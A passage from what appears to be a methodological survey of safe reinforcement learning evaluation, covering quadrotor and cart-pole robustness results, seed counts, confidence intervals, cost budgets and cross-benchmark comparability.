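The lower risks are still high. Training used a cost limit of 10 per quadrotor episode and 1 per cart-pole episode. If each violating step costs 1, these limits correspond to risks of 0.04 for the quadrotor and 0.007 for the cart-pole. Only two of the 84 risk figures in the table meet these limits, those for CUP and Fuz-CUP in quadrotor tracking with observation noise. The lowest cart-pole risk is 0.14, or 21 violating steps against a limit of one. The limits applied during training, so the disturbances may account for much of the excess, but you can't tell from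 the returns that nearly every controller exceeded its limit.

Wan and colleagues also tested PPOL with and without Fuz-RL on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a point-shaped robot, using 5 seeds and 5 test episodes per seed. They concluded that Fuz-RL improved both return and safety, but they show the results only as curves, without numerical values. They trained with disturbances of size 0.5 and tested with noise from 0 to 0.5, so the tests never went beyond the disturbance size used in training. The cost limit was 0.1, which would be very strict if it applied per episode but lenient if it applied per step, since it would then allow violations on a tenth of all steps.

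### Two equal returns in quadrotor tracking

In quadrotor tracking with observation noise, CUP and CPPO have nearly the same return, 151 and 152, but CUP spends about 10 of 250 steps outside the height limits (a risk of 0.04), while CPPO spends more than 190 (0.77). PPOL has by far the highest return of the algorithms compared, 218, but spends about 120 steps outside the limits.

PPOL's high return and high risk are what one would expect if the target path leaves the permitted band. For example, a drone that exactly followed a circle with a radius of 1 metre, centred at a height of 1 metre, would be outside the band two-thirds of the time. But a trade-off between tracking and safety cannot explain CPPO's results, because CPPO has both a lower return and a higher risk than PPOL.

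Fuz-CUP and CUP both have a risk of 0.04, but Fuz-CUP has the higher return, at 175. RAMU has a return of 176 and a risk of 0.05. Anyone who needs to stay within the limit of 10 violating steps would choose Fuz-CUP, while a ranking by return alone would put PPOL first. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, uses such a ranking for quadrotor stabilisation under observation noise. It lists PPOL first because its return is 164, compared with 161 for Fuz-PPOL, although PPOL's risk is almost twice as high.

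### Different flights behind the same average

No return in the table exceeds the number of steps in an episode. This fits an exponentiated reward of at most 1 per step, although the paper describes the reward only as a weighted sum of errors. Suppose the reward is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the target in metres. A return of 151 over 250 steps could then come from a drone that always flies about 1 metre off the path, or from one that tracks the path perfectly for 151 steps and then crashes.

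Over many episodes, a mix of perfect flights and immediate crashes can also produce a similar average. If six flights in ten are perfect and the other four crash immediately, the average is 150. If every flight is perfect in the 13 mildest of 21 noise settings and crashes immediately in the remaining eight, the average is 155. An engineer would respond differently to each case. A steady offset suggests a wrong parameter, a crash at the same point in every flight suggests a difficult part of the path, and a sudden failure above a certain noise level might call for a better sensor.

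The standard deviation can rule out some explanations of an average. CUP's was 14, whereas a mixture of perfect flights and immediate crashes would have given a standard deviation over 120. Under action disturbance, PPOL's tracking return was 104 ± 79, which could come from flights that return 183 half the time and 25 the other half, with none near 104. Under the same disturbance, RAMU's stabilisation return was 28 ± 33, a range that extends below zero. If the reward is never negative, the returns must be lopsided, with many close to zero and a few much higher.

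The table also has no results without disturbance. PPOL's return of 218 could mean that noise hardly affected a controller that would otherwise return 220, or that noise cut the return by about a tenth from 240.

### Positive, negative and zero noise

A normal distribution with mean zero is symmetric, so multiplying a draw by −0.5 gives the same distribution as multiplying it by 0.5. If the code applies the noise as the formula describes, the 21 settings contain only 11 different tests, one without noise and ten with different noise sizes that are each tested twice. Runs at −0.5 and 0.5 will differ because the same draw pushes the reading in opposite directions, but their expected returns are equal. The same applies to the noise in mass and pole length.

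The sign of the push on the actions does matter. A positive push on both rotor pairs lifts the quadrotor and a negative one makes it sink, and it may have more spare thrust in one direction than the other.

Testing each noise size twice does no harm in itself, but it affects the average because the zero setting counts only once. Suppose one drone's return falls steadily from 250 without noise to 100 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Another returns 200 for noise up to 0.8, then fails abruptly and returns 50 at 0.9 and 1. The choice of settings determines which has the higher average:

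| Settings in the average | Steady decline | Abrupt failure |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, from −1 to 1 | 171.4 | 171.4 |
| The 11 different sizes, each counted once | 175.0 | 172.7 |
| The ten sizes above zero | 167.5 | 170.0 |
| The nine sizes up to 0.8 | 190.0 | 200.0 |

The first three rows differ only in how they count the same test results, but the first gives a tie and the next two give each drone one win. The margins are small, but so are many of the differences between methods in the main table. In the last row, the sweep stops at 0.8, which gives the second drone a clear lead because it leaves out the two noise sizes at which that drone fails.

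An average with equal weights also assumes that every noise size is equally likely. For a particular drone, the relevant figure is

$$\bar J = \sum_\varepsilon p(\varepsilon)\, J(\varepsilon),$$

where $J(\varepsilon)$ is the average return at noise size $\varepsilon$ and $p(\varepsilon)$ is how often that size occurs in use. With a good sensor whose noise never exceeds 0.2, the first drone is better. With one whose noise varies between 0.5 and 0.8, the second is.

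### Worst case, tail average and curve

A worst-case summary reports the lowest return. In the example, this is 100 for the drone whose return declines steadily and 50 for the one that fails abruptly, so it separates two controllers that tie on the 21-setting average. But it depends entirely on the most severe setting. In the cart-pole action tests, the controller's own force ranges from −1 to 1, according to the appendix. If the push is in the same units, then at both ends of the sweep it equals the largest force the controller can apply. The controller can cancel the push but has no force left to correct the pole in one direction. The worst-case return from those settings would be poor for every controller and would barely distinguish them.

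The lowest return in a set of random episodes also depends on how many episodes there are. If a controller crashes in 1% of episodes, a set of 10 has about a 10% chance of including a crash, and a set of 100 has a 63% chance. A controller tested on more episodes can therefore look worse.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. It is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes:

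$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(J) = \mathbb E\,[\,J \mid J \le q_\alpha\,],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the return that a share $\alpha$ of episodes do not exceed. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst case. For the two drones, the average over the worst four of the 21 settings is 107.5 for the steady decline and 50 for the abrupt failure. Across 100 episodes, a CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ averages the ten worst, so a single unlucky episode has a limited effect.

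The CVaR of return averages return over the lowest-return episodes, so it does not measure cost. CPPO uses CVaR to guard against very low returns during training, yet its risk in quadrotor tracking is the highest in the table under observation and dynamics uncertainty. The episodes with the lowest returns may not be the ones with the highest costs, because a drone can earn a good return while flying above the ceiling. A summary of safety needs the average cost over the highest-cost episodes.

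A curve of return against noise size keeps the information that these single figures discard. In the example, it would show that the steadily declining drone is better below a noise size of about 0.33, the other drone is better from there to 0.8, and the order changes again at 0.9. Wan and colleagues plot such curves for return and risk in their appendix. In her cart-pole study, Glossop increased the white noise from zero and reported curves throughout, which avoids both the repeated noise sizes and having to choose weights. Each point on a curve is still an average over episodes, so a sudden rise in failures at one noise size can look like a gradual loss of accuracy.

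The choice between the mean and the worst case also affects how a controller trains. Wan and colleagues compared Fuz-RL with a min-max method, which plans for the worst disturbance, on a simple system with a position and a speed. The min-max method kept to the states from which it could stay safe under any permitted disturbance, which were only 23.6% of the states within the limits. Fuz-RL earned 2.17 times the min-max method's return, with a safety rate of 97%.

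The reward in that test favoured risky controllers. Both variables had to stay between −2 and 2, but the two highest peaks of the reward lay outside these limits, where both variables equalled 2.2 or −2.2. At the permitted corner nearest each of these peaks, the reward was 4.76 per step, while the two peaks inside the limits gave only 4. A controller that kept a margin from the corner therefore earned a lower return by design, and the ratio of 2.17 partly measures how close to the limit each method operated.

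### A reward that favours the crash

Which of two controllers ranks higher can also depend on how the reward is defined for episodes that end early. Suppose Controller A flies for all 250 steps but is always 0.1 metres off target. Controller B is exactly on target until step 200, when it fails and the episode ends without a penalty. With a weight of 1 on position and none on effort, the quadratic cost of Yuan and colleagues is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$ per step for A, and the exponentiated version is $\exp(-0.005) \approx 0.995$ per step.

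| Reward | Return of A | Return of B | Average per step, A | Average per step, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step survived | 250 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Negated quadratic cost | −1.25 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Exponentiated cost | 248.75 | 200 | 0.995 | 1 |

The flights are the same under all three rewards, but A scores higher under the survival reward and the exponentiated cost, while B scores higher under the negated cost. Under the negated cost, B would beat any controller with nonzero error. Under the exponentiated cost, A scores higher than B as long as A's error is below 0.67 metres.

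The last two columns show each return divided by the number of steps completed. This hides B's failure, and B ties with A or beats it under every reward. Glossop averaged returns this way and found the same effect. When she applied a large, constant push to the cart, SAC scored slightly higher than the other controllers because it failed quickly and had fewer steps to average over. Her visualisations show SAC failing at a push of 4.5 newtons while PPO kept the pole up. The same thing happened when she disturbed the pole with a sawtooth-shaped force.

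When the return is the negated cost, a large enough penalty for failing can correct the ranking of controllers. In the example, a penalty above 1.25 puts A ahead. A penalty that works for every controller must exceed the largest cost a surviving controller could build up. For a drone that might be 2 metres off target for a whole episode, that is $\tfrac12 \times 2^2 \times 250 = 500$. Researchers can also keep adding the cost of the crashed state at each step until step 250, or report the share of completed episodes separately.

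The same flaw can affect training, because an agent that maximises a negated cost may learn to end the episode early rather than continue badly. The Farama Foundation's documentation for highway-env, a set of simulated driving tasks, says that negative rewards are forbidden because an agent might cause a collision to avoid further losses. The package's parking task does use the negative distance to the goal as a reward, but it subtracts a separate penalty for collisions.

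Percentage gains also depend on the reward convention. Wan and colleagues tested Fuz-PPOL on a simulated power grid, where returns are negative. With noisy frequency readings, it raised the return from −5,456 to −4,822, which they describe as 11.6% higher. Adding 6,000 to every episode's return would not change the controllers' behaviour, but the returns would become 544 and 1,178, a gain of 117%. The percentage fall in risk, from 0.17 to 0.14, does not depend on such a choice, because zero risk has a fixed meaning.

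### High return with failed safety

In the Fuz-RL table, methods with similar returns have very different risks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* that false sensor readings can also make a single policy riskier without lowering its return. The goal in a CMDP is the highest return within a cost budget, so any policy with a higher return than the best safe policy must exceed the budget. They call such policies "tempting". A disturbance that turns a safe policy into a tempting one raises both its return and its cost.

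They trained PPO-Lagrangian policies for a simulated car, drone and ant. In the Run task, the robots earn reward for speed but incur cost if they exceed a speed limit or cross a boundary. In the Circle task, they earn reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The trained policies had almost no violations when the readings were correct.

Liu and colleagues then shifted every reading by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. In their "maximum reward" attack, an algorithm selects the false reading that leads to the highest expected return. The results are averages over 50 episodes with each of 5 seeds:

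| Task | Return, true readings | Cost | Return, false readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 0.2 | 625 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 0 | 359 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 1.3 | 714 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 1.3 | 296 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 4.6 | 122 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 4.5 | 232 | 81 |

In four of the six tasks, the false readings raised the return while the cost rose sharply. In Car-Run, the return rose by 11% and the cost went from almost zero to 184. This could happen if the car receives a speed reading slightly below its true speed and accelerates past the limit. An operator who monitored only the return would conclude that the car was doing better.

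The car and drone in the Circle task are exceptions. The drone's return fell by more than 80%, so average return would have shown a problem. But the drone had the largest loss of return and the smallest increase in cost, so the two measures differ on how severe the problem was.

An attack designed to reduce return may cause few safety violations. Liu and colleagues also tried an existing attack, which feeds the policy whichever false reading changes its action most. It lowered returns but was poor at causing violations, and on Car-Circle it caused fewer than random noise did. They suggest that a robot doing badly at its task may stay away from dangerous areas. For example, a car that barely moves cannot break a speed limit. Worst-case return is therefore a poor guide to worst-case safety, because the two can come from different disturbances.

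Adversarial training restored much of the safety but lowered the return. When policies were trained against an attack that maximises cost, the car's cost under the maximum reward attack fell from 184 to 0.02, and its return fell from 625 to 549. Ranking the policies by return under attack would therefore put the unprotected one first. Without false readings, the protected car returned 506, about 10% less than the unprotected one. The drop was much larger for Drone-Circle, where the return without false readings fell from 707 to 310.

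Training with random noise protected policies less reliably. A car trained this way still had a cost of 184 under the maximum reward attack, while a drone trained this way on the Run task had a cost of 33 instead of 79. Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much false readings can raise the cost. The limit grows with the size of the reading error and with how strongly the policy's actions depend on its readings, so it is lower for a policy that reacts less sharply.

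Cost alone can mislead in the opposite direction. Another training method in the study produced a drone with a cost of zero under every attack, but its return was about 0.3 because it hardly moved. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded from their safety ranking any policy that earned less than 30% of the unprotected policy's return without false readings.

The attacks do more harm than ordinary sensor noise because an algorithm computes each false reading from the policy itself. In most of the tasks, random shifts within the same bounds raised the cost far less. Two studies from 2026, the Fuz-RL study and the drawer test by Chen and colleagues, found a gap between task performance and safety even without such an attack. But both compared different methods under the same disturbance, whereas Liu and colleagues tested one policy with both true and false readings. The Liu study is therefore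 more direct evidence that a policy's return can hold steady, or even rise, while a disturbance makes the policy unsafe.

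## How many runs does it take to trust a difference?

Most studies compare methods, and a method produces a different policy each time it is trained. If one method returns 175 on average and another 151, the gap may come from the methods or from luck in a handful of training runs.

### Seeds, episodes and disturbance settings

The returns averaged in a benchmark result vary for three reasons. The training seed determines a network's starting weights and the experience it learns from, so one seed can produce a competent policy and another a policy that crashes. The same policy also earns different returns in different episodes, because the starting state and the noise change. Finally, a policy's average return depends on which disturbance settings the test includes.

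Running more episodes reduces only the effect of episode-to-episode variation. Suppose the true average returns of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of 20, and the episodes of any one policy vary around its average with a standard deviation of 30. With $n_s$ seeds and $n_e$ episodes per seed, the standard error of the overall mean, its typical distance from the value that unlimited runs would give, is

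$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{n_s} + \frac{30^2}{n_s\,n_e}}.$$

Ten seeds with ten episodes each give a standard error of 7.0. Increasing the episodes to 1,000 per seed lowers it only to 6.3, while using 40 seeds with ten episodes each lowers it to 3.5. Treating the original 100 episodes as independent would give 3.6, overstating the experiment's precision by about a factor of two. Extra episodes measure the same ten policies more precisely, but give little information about the policies that new seeds would produce. The ± values that Wan and colleagues report combine variation between seeds with variation between episodes, so readers can't work out the standard error from them.

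In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these effects separately in a small grid world. The study trained a network with memory and one without, using 30 seeds for each, and tested every trained network several times on the same 64 maps. When each network was tested once, chance in the evaluation accounted for 25% of the variation between seeds in the gap between the two networks, and real differences between training runs accounted for the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points in success rate, an experimenter would need 3 seeds, compared with 11 for a gap of 10 points and 43 for a gap of 5. Testing each network three times instead of once would only reduce the 43 to 36.

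The maps in that study correspond to disturbance settings in a control benchmark. As long as both networks face the same maps, a hard map adds no uncertainty to the comparison on those maps. Estimating the gap to within ±5 points required 21 seeds for those maps, but 178 for a claim about new maps. Reveron-Fonseca concludes that claims about new maps need more maps rather than more seeds. Likewise, a cart-pole test with three pole lengths can't support a precise claim about pole length in general, however many seeds it uses.

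The numbers from a grid world won't carry over to a quadrotor, but the way they grow will. To compare two methods whose results vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of seeds each method needs to show a true gap $\Delta$ is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL in the later stages of language-model training, works this out for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A gap of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points take 44 and 2 points take 99. In the example above, where $\sigma$ is 20, a gap of 24 in return takes 11 seeds per method and a gap of 3 takes about 700.

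### Eight methods on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues used the speed of CRAX to measure how much seeds matter in safe RL. They trained PPO and seven safe RL methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24 settings. They ran each method with ten seeds and 500 million simulation steps per seed. A method won a setting if it earned the highest reward among the methods with an average cost below the budget of 25.

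| Method | Treatment of cost | Wins | Settings within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a price on cost | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the price with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the safety budget to the observation | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
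| FOCOPS | Limits each policy update and bounds expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

CRAX injects no noise, so the study shows the effects of seeds and tuning but not of disturbances. Adding a disturbance could make results differ more or less between seeds.

To find out how many seeds a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over the tasks, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. With ten seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

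If only the standard error changed, going from three to five seeds would reduce 40% to 31%. A t interval would explain the larger drop to 22%, because it is extra wide when there are too few runs to estimate the spread between them well.

An interval from three seeds can be narrow by chance. On two tasks, one with a robot arm and one in which a point-shaped robot pushes a block, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to agree. An experimenter who stopped after three runs could not have told from those results that the agreement was accidental.

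Running more seeds also takes more computing time. Tomilin and colleagues' full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

### A cost of 24.9 or 25.1

Some of the wins in the table depend on tiny differences in cost. On the easiest level of Point Goal, where a point-shaped robot visits goals among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS had a higher reward, 37.2, but did not qualify because its cost was 25.1.

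Such near misses are common because several methods adjust their behaviour until cost is close to the budget. Of the 192 average costs in the full results, 17 lie within 0.3 of 25. Raising the cut-off to 25.4 would change the winner in three of the 24 settings and give CRPO five wins instead of three. PPO-Lagrangian would lose one of its two wins but be within budget in every setting, because its only failure was a cost of 25.3.

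Other wins have small margins in reward. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot steps around hazards, P3O beat PPOSauté by 0.5%, while the typical interval on that task is about 30% with ten seeds. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 against 0.0 for four others. The remaining three methods earned at least 15 but had costs above 100. Eight wins against six is therefore weak evidence that P3O is better than FOCOPS. The difference between PPO-Lagrangian's 96% and PPOSauté's 25% is far too large for near misses to explain.

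Reveron-Fonseca found the same weakness in a pass-or-fail verdict on whether a network had learned its task. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in that verdict, and evaluating the same saved networks again changed the verdict for 8 of 30. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of networks that pass would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for a 10-point difference in success rate. For safe RL, average cost with an interval is likewise more informative than a label of safe or unsafe.

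### Tuning can change the order

The main CRAX comparison used settings from Brax, a GPU simulator, whose defaults suit walking robots without constraints. Tomilin and colleagues also varied these settings one at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps. One was PPO's clip value, which discourages large changes to the policy more strongly when it is small. Another was the entropy coefficient, which rewards randomness in the robot's actions. On the easiest level of Point Push, the block-pushing task, the average rewards were:

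| Method | Original settings | Clip 0.1 instead of 0.3 | Entropy coefficient 0.02 instead of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 81 | 70 |
| PPOPID | 31 | 81 | 70 |
| P3O | 34 | 82 | 75 |
| FOCOPS | 50 | Not used | 29 |

FOCOPS ranked first with the original settings and last after either change. The clip value is unrelated to safety, but it affected reward much more than the choice among the three PPO-based methods did. With the smaller clip value, those three methods had costs of 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9, so only PPO-Lagrangian would count as safe under the strict cut-off.

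Giving every method the same settings does not make a comparison fair, because a setting can help one method and hurt another. The higher entropy coefficient more than doubled the reward of the PPO-based methods but cut that of FOCOPS by about 40%. FOCOPS also improved from 53 to 71 when Tomilin and colleagues tuned one of its own parameters in a sweep with 500 million steps. The 53 is uncertain, because the same settings averaged 64 over the ten seeds of the main comparison.

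Tuning also introduces a bias if the experimenter reports the best result from the search. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each gets three seeds whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten averages will typically be about 9 points above the true value. A method tried with ten settings would then seem to beat an identical method tried with one. Reveron-Fonseca avoided this by choosing learning rates on three tuning seeds that were excluded from the results.

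### Bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean

In 2021, RL papers commonly reported a mean or median over three to ten runs with no uncertainty interval. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues tested how reliable this practice was in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs. The median score varied so much between samples that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. They also re-examined published results on six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat.

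"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends summarizing scores with the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight training runs return 20, 30, 180, 195, 200, 205, 210 and 220. The mean is 157.5, and the IQM is the average of the middle four, 195. One extreme run has little influence on the IQM, and estimating the IQM takes fewer runs than estimating the median to the same precision.

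The runs that the IQM discards may be the most important ones in a safety study. Two of the eight policies in the example probably crash, but the IQM would be the same if they returned 170. An IQM of cost would leave out the quarter of runs with the most violations. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score. The same plot for cost would show how many training runs ended over budget.

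Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing the interval with the bootstrap, which draws a new set of runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values forms the interval. The stratified version draws runs separately within each task. They found that this version worked well with ten runs per task but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

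The mean of three runs on one task illustrates why. A random draw picks the lowest run all three times with probability 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the "95%" interval extends exactly from the lowest run to the highest. If scores are symmetric around their true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

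A bootstrap that pools 26 games has much more data than one that pools a cart-pole and a quadrotor. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but advises researchers to check whether their data suit a t interval, which can be narrower for the same number of runs. A t interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across the $n$ seeds. For a 95% interval with three seeds, the multiple is 4.30. The usual 1.96 is for large samples, and with three seeds from a normal distribution it gives an interval that contains the true mean only 81% of the time.

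None of these intervals accounts for the number of comparisons in a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the subject, warns that ordinary confidence levels become misleading when a study compares many algorithms on many tasks. If two identical methods are compared in 24 independent settings, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 71%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which here makes each interval about 60% wider.

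### No violations in 100 episodes

Safety tests often end with no violations at all, and a standard deviation of zero gives no idea of the remaining risk. If a controller violates its limit with probability $p$ in each independent episode, it gets through $n$ episodes without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

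$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Independent episodes, all without a violation | Violation rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even a violation rate of 0.03% per episode can be too high for practical use. An episode of 250 steps at 50 steps per second lasts five seconds, so an hour of flight is equivalent to 720 episodes. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in the hour is about 19%.

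The formula requires independent episodes, which is a problem for studies that run several episodes per seed. A study with ten seeds and ten episodes per seed has 100 episodes, and the 3% limit applies if every policy carries the same small risk. But if most training runs produce a safe policy and a few produce one that violates the constraints in every episode, the study has only ten independent trials. Even if all ten policies are safe, up to 26% of future training runs could be unsafe. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) treats each training seed as one trial when it calculates its intervals, so an outcome that occurs in none of its 50 seeds could still have a probability of up to 7.1%. The formula above gives 5.8% instead because it puts the whole 5% error on one side.

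Yun and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each method, but these also came from ten trained policies, so the number of episodes alone cannot rule out that an eleventh policy trained the same way would be unsafe.

Testing several disturbance settings leaves fewer episodes for each. If 100 episodes cover ten noise sizes equally, only ten test the strongest noise, and even if none has a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate there is again 26%. Ten episodes per seed can show that a method violates its constraints often, as they did for most controllers in the Fuz-RL study, but not that violations are rare. Comparing two low rates takes even more data. Distinguishing a violation rate of 1% from one of 2%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, takes about 2,300 independent episodes per method.

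### What to state beside the result

For each disturbance setting, a paper should report both the number of training seeds and the number of test episodes per seed, because "100 runs" could mean 100 trained policies or one policy tested 100 times. Listing the seeds helps others repeat the experiment, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that fixing them does not show how the method would perform with different seeds.

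The tuning budget is the number of settings tried for each method, including the baselines, and the number of seeds used for each setting. Readers also need to know whether the final result includes runs from those seeds.

The paper should also state which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, it tested. Agarwal and colleagues found that scoring an algorithm by its best performance during training instead of its final performance could change results by more than the true difference between algorithms. In one case, this made the game-playing algorithm CURL look better than an older one that was probably superior. In safe RL, the checkpoint with the highest return may be one that exceeded the budget. On CRAX's humanoid speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O all exceeded the budget during training but ended within it. A fixed rule, such as always testing the final checkpoint,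 avoids having to choose among checkpoints. If the rule is to pick the best checkpoint, the paper should use separate episodes to select it and to score it.

A paper should state whether a ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval, because with ten seeds the standard deviation is more than three times the standard error. For an interval, it should also give the type (t or bootstrap) and confirm that the calculation treats seeds, not episodes, as the independent units. If the paper publishes the return and cost of every run, as Agarwal and colleagues urge, readers can calculate any of these themselves.

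## Can results be compared across benchmarks?

Running more seeds makes a result more precise, but it does not make it comparable with a result from another study. Two studies from 2026 used the 2D quadrotor from safe-control-gym on a tracking task. Wan and colleagues reported a return of 218 for PPO-Lagrangian with noisy readings. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, reported 194 for SAC-Lagrangian and described no added noise. Taken at face value, these returns suggest that the quadrotor performed better with noisier readings.

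### What has to match

Returns from two studies are comparable only if both used the same reward with the same weights. Return scales usually differ widely between suites. In Kushwaha and Biron's own tests, plain SAC returned 196 on quadrotor tracking and 7,741 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

Episodes must also have the same length and end for the same reasons. Both quadrotor studies seem to use 250-step episodes, since Kushwaha and Biron's SAC policy had a cost of 31.4 and violated its constraint on 12.5% of steps. On their HalfCheetah task, which comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a cost of 979 and a violation rate of 97.9% imply 1,000-step episodes.

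The rules for ending an episode vary even within Safety-Gymnasium. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier-based safety filter on robots with speed limits. A HalfCheetah episode continues after the robot topples or breaks the limit, whereas unsafe behaviour on Walker, another two-legged robot, often ends the episode early. A Walker that falls therefore has less time to accumulate reward or violations.

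The constraints in the two quadrotor studies differ too. Wan and colleagues' drone had to stay between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, while Kushwaha and Biron set only a minimum height, so flying too high was a violation only in the first study. This may explain part of the gap between their violation rates, 48% and 1.5%.

The effect of noise depends on how close the limits are. Suppose a position sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A quadrotor in the middle of a one-metre band is half a metre from each limit, so noise would put fewer than one in a million readings outside the band. Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole has limits 0.2 metres either side of the centre. With the same sensor, a centred cart would appear outside them in about 5% of readings.

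Results also depend on whether the disturbance is present in training or only at test. Some filters estimate their safety margin from recorded data. If the data include the disturbance, the margin widens to cover it. If the disturbance first appears at test, the margin may be too small, so the same filter could pass one test and fail the other even when the disturbance is identical.

Counts of training steps can understate the data used by a method that starts with a prior model. CAPSULE and the methods it was compared with each trained for a million steps in the simulator, but CAPSULE had already learned a dynamics model from another million recorded transitions, so it used twice as much data.

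safe-control-gym can run on PyBullet, while the Safety-Gymnasium robots run on MuJoCo, which may handle contact and friction differently. Software versions can also affect results within a suite. In a task name such as SafetyWalker2d-v1, the suffix gives the task's version but not the simulator's. Before comparing a new method with published figures, a researcher can rerun one published baseline on the new installation. If its return or cost differs from the published value, the published figures for the other methods are also unreliable for comparison.

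### A budget of 25

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) sets a cost limit of 25 on all nine of its Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the same limit as in CRAX. Suppose the cost is 1 for each violating step and 0 otherwise, and episodes last 1,000 steps. A policy that violates the constraint on 25 steps of every episode, or 2.5% of the time, stays within the limit, so a study using that limit could call it completely safe. Under a per-step constraint, every one of those episodes fails, so another study could give the same policy a safety rate of zero.

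*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter kind of constraint for teams of agents. It requires $c(x)\le 0$ at every moment, and its training objective includes the highest future value of $c$.

The same budget is also stricter in longer episodes. A cost budget of 25 allows violations on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode, but on 10% in a 250-step quadrotor flight. A robot that falls after 100 steps could have violated the constraints on a quarter of them and still be within budget.

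Discounting can change what a cost budget allows by another factor of ten. Belouadah and colleagues define the constraint with discounted cost but measure safety by the average undiscounted cost of an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation on every step gives a discounted cost of about 100, so a discounted budget of 25 would allow violations on a quarter of all steps. Reproducing the study from its formal definition could therefore give a much looser constraint than the one used in the results.

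### Six measures of safety

Recent papers also count violations differently. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of training episodes that exceed the budget and the size of the excess. Belouadah and colleagues report the share of training epochs with an average cost over budget, leaving out the first 30% of training. An epoch is a batch of episodes between rounds of policy updates. Narava and colleagues plot the number of violations in test episodes, while Kushwaha and Biron give the share of test steps in violation. In the PS2-RL study described earlier, Yun and colleagues gave the share of test episodes with no violations.

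To see how much the choice matters, consider three policies, each with ten episodes:

- Policy A completes 1,000 steps in every episode and violates the constraint on 24 of them.
- Policy B also completes every episode. It violates the constraint on 240 steps of one episode and never in the other nine.
- Policy C falls after 100 steps in every episode, having violated the constraint on 20 of them.

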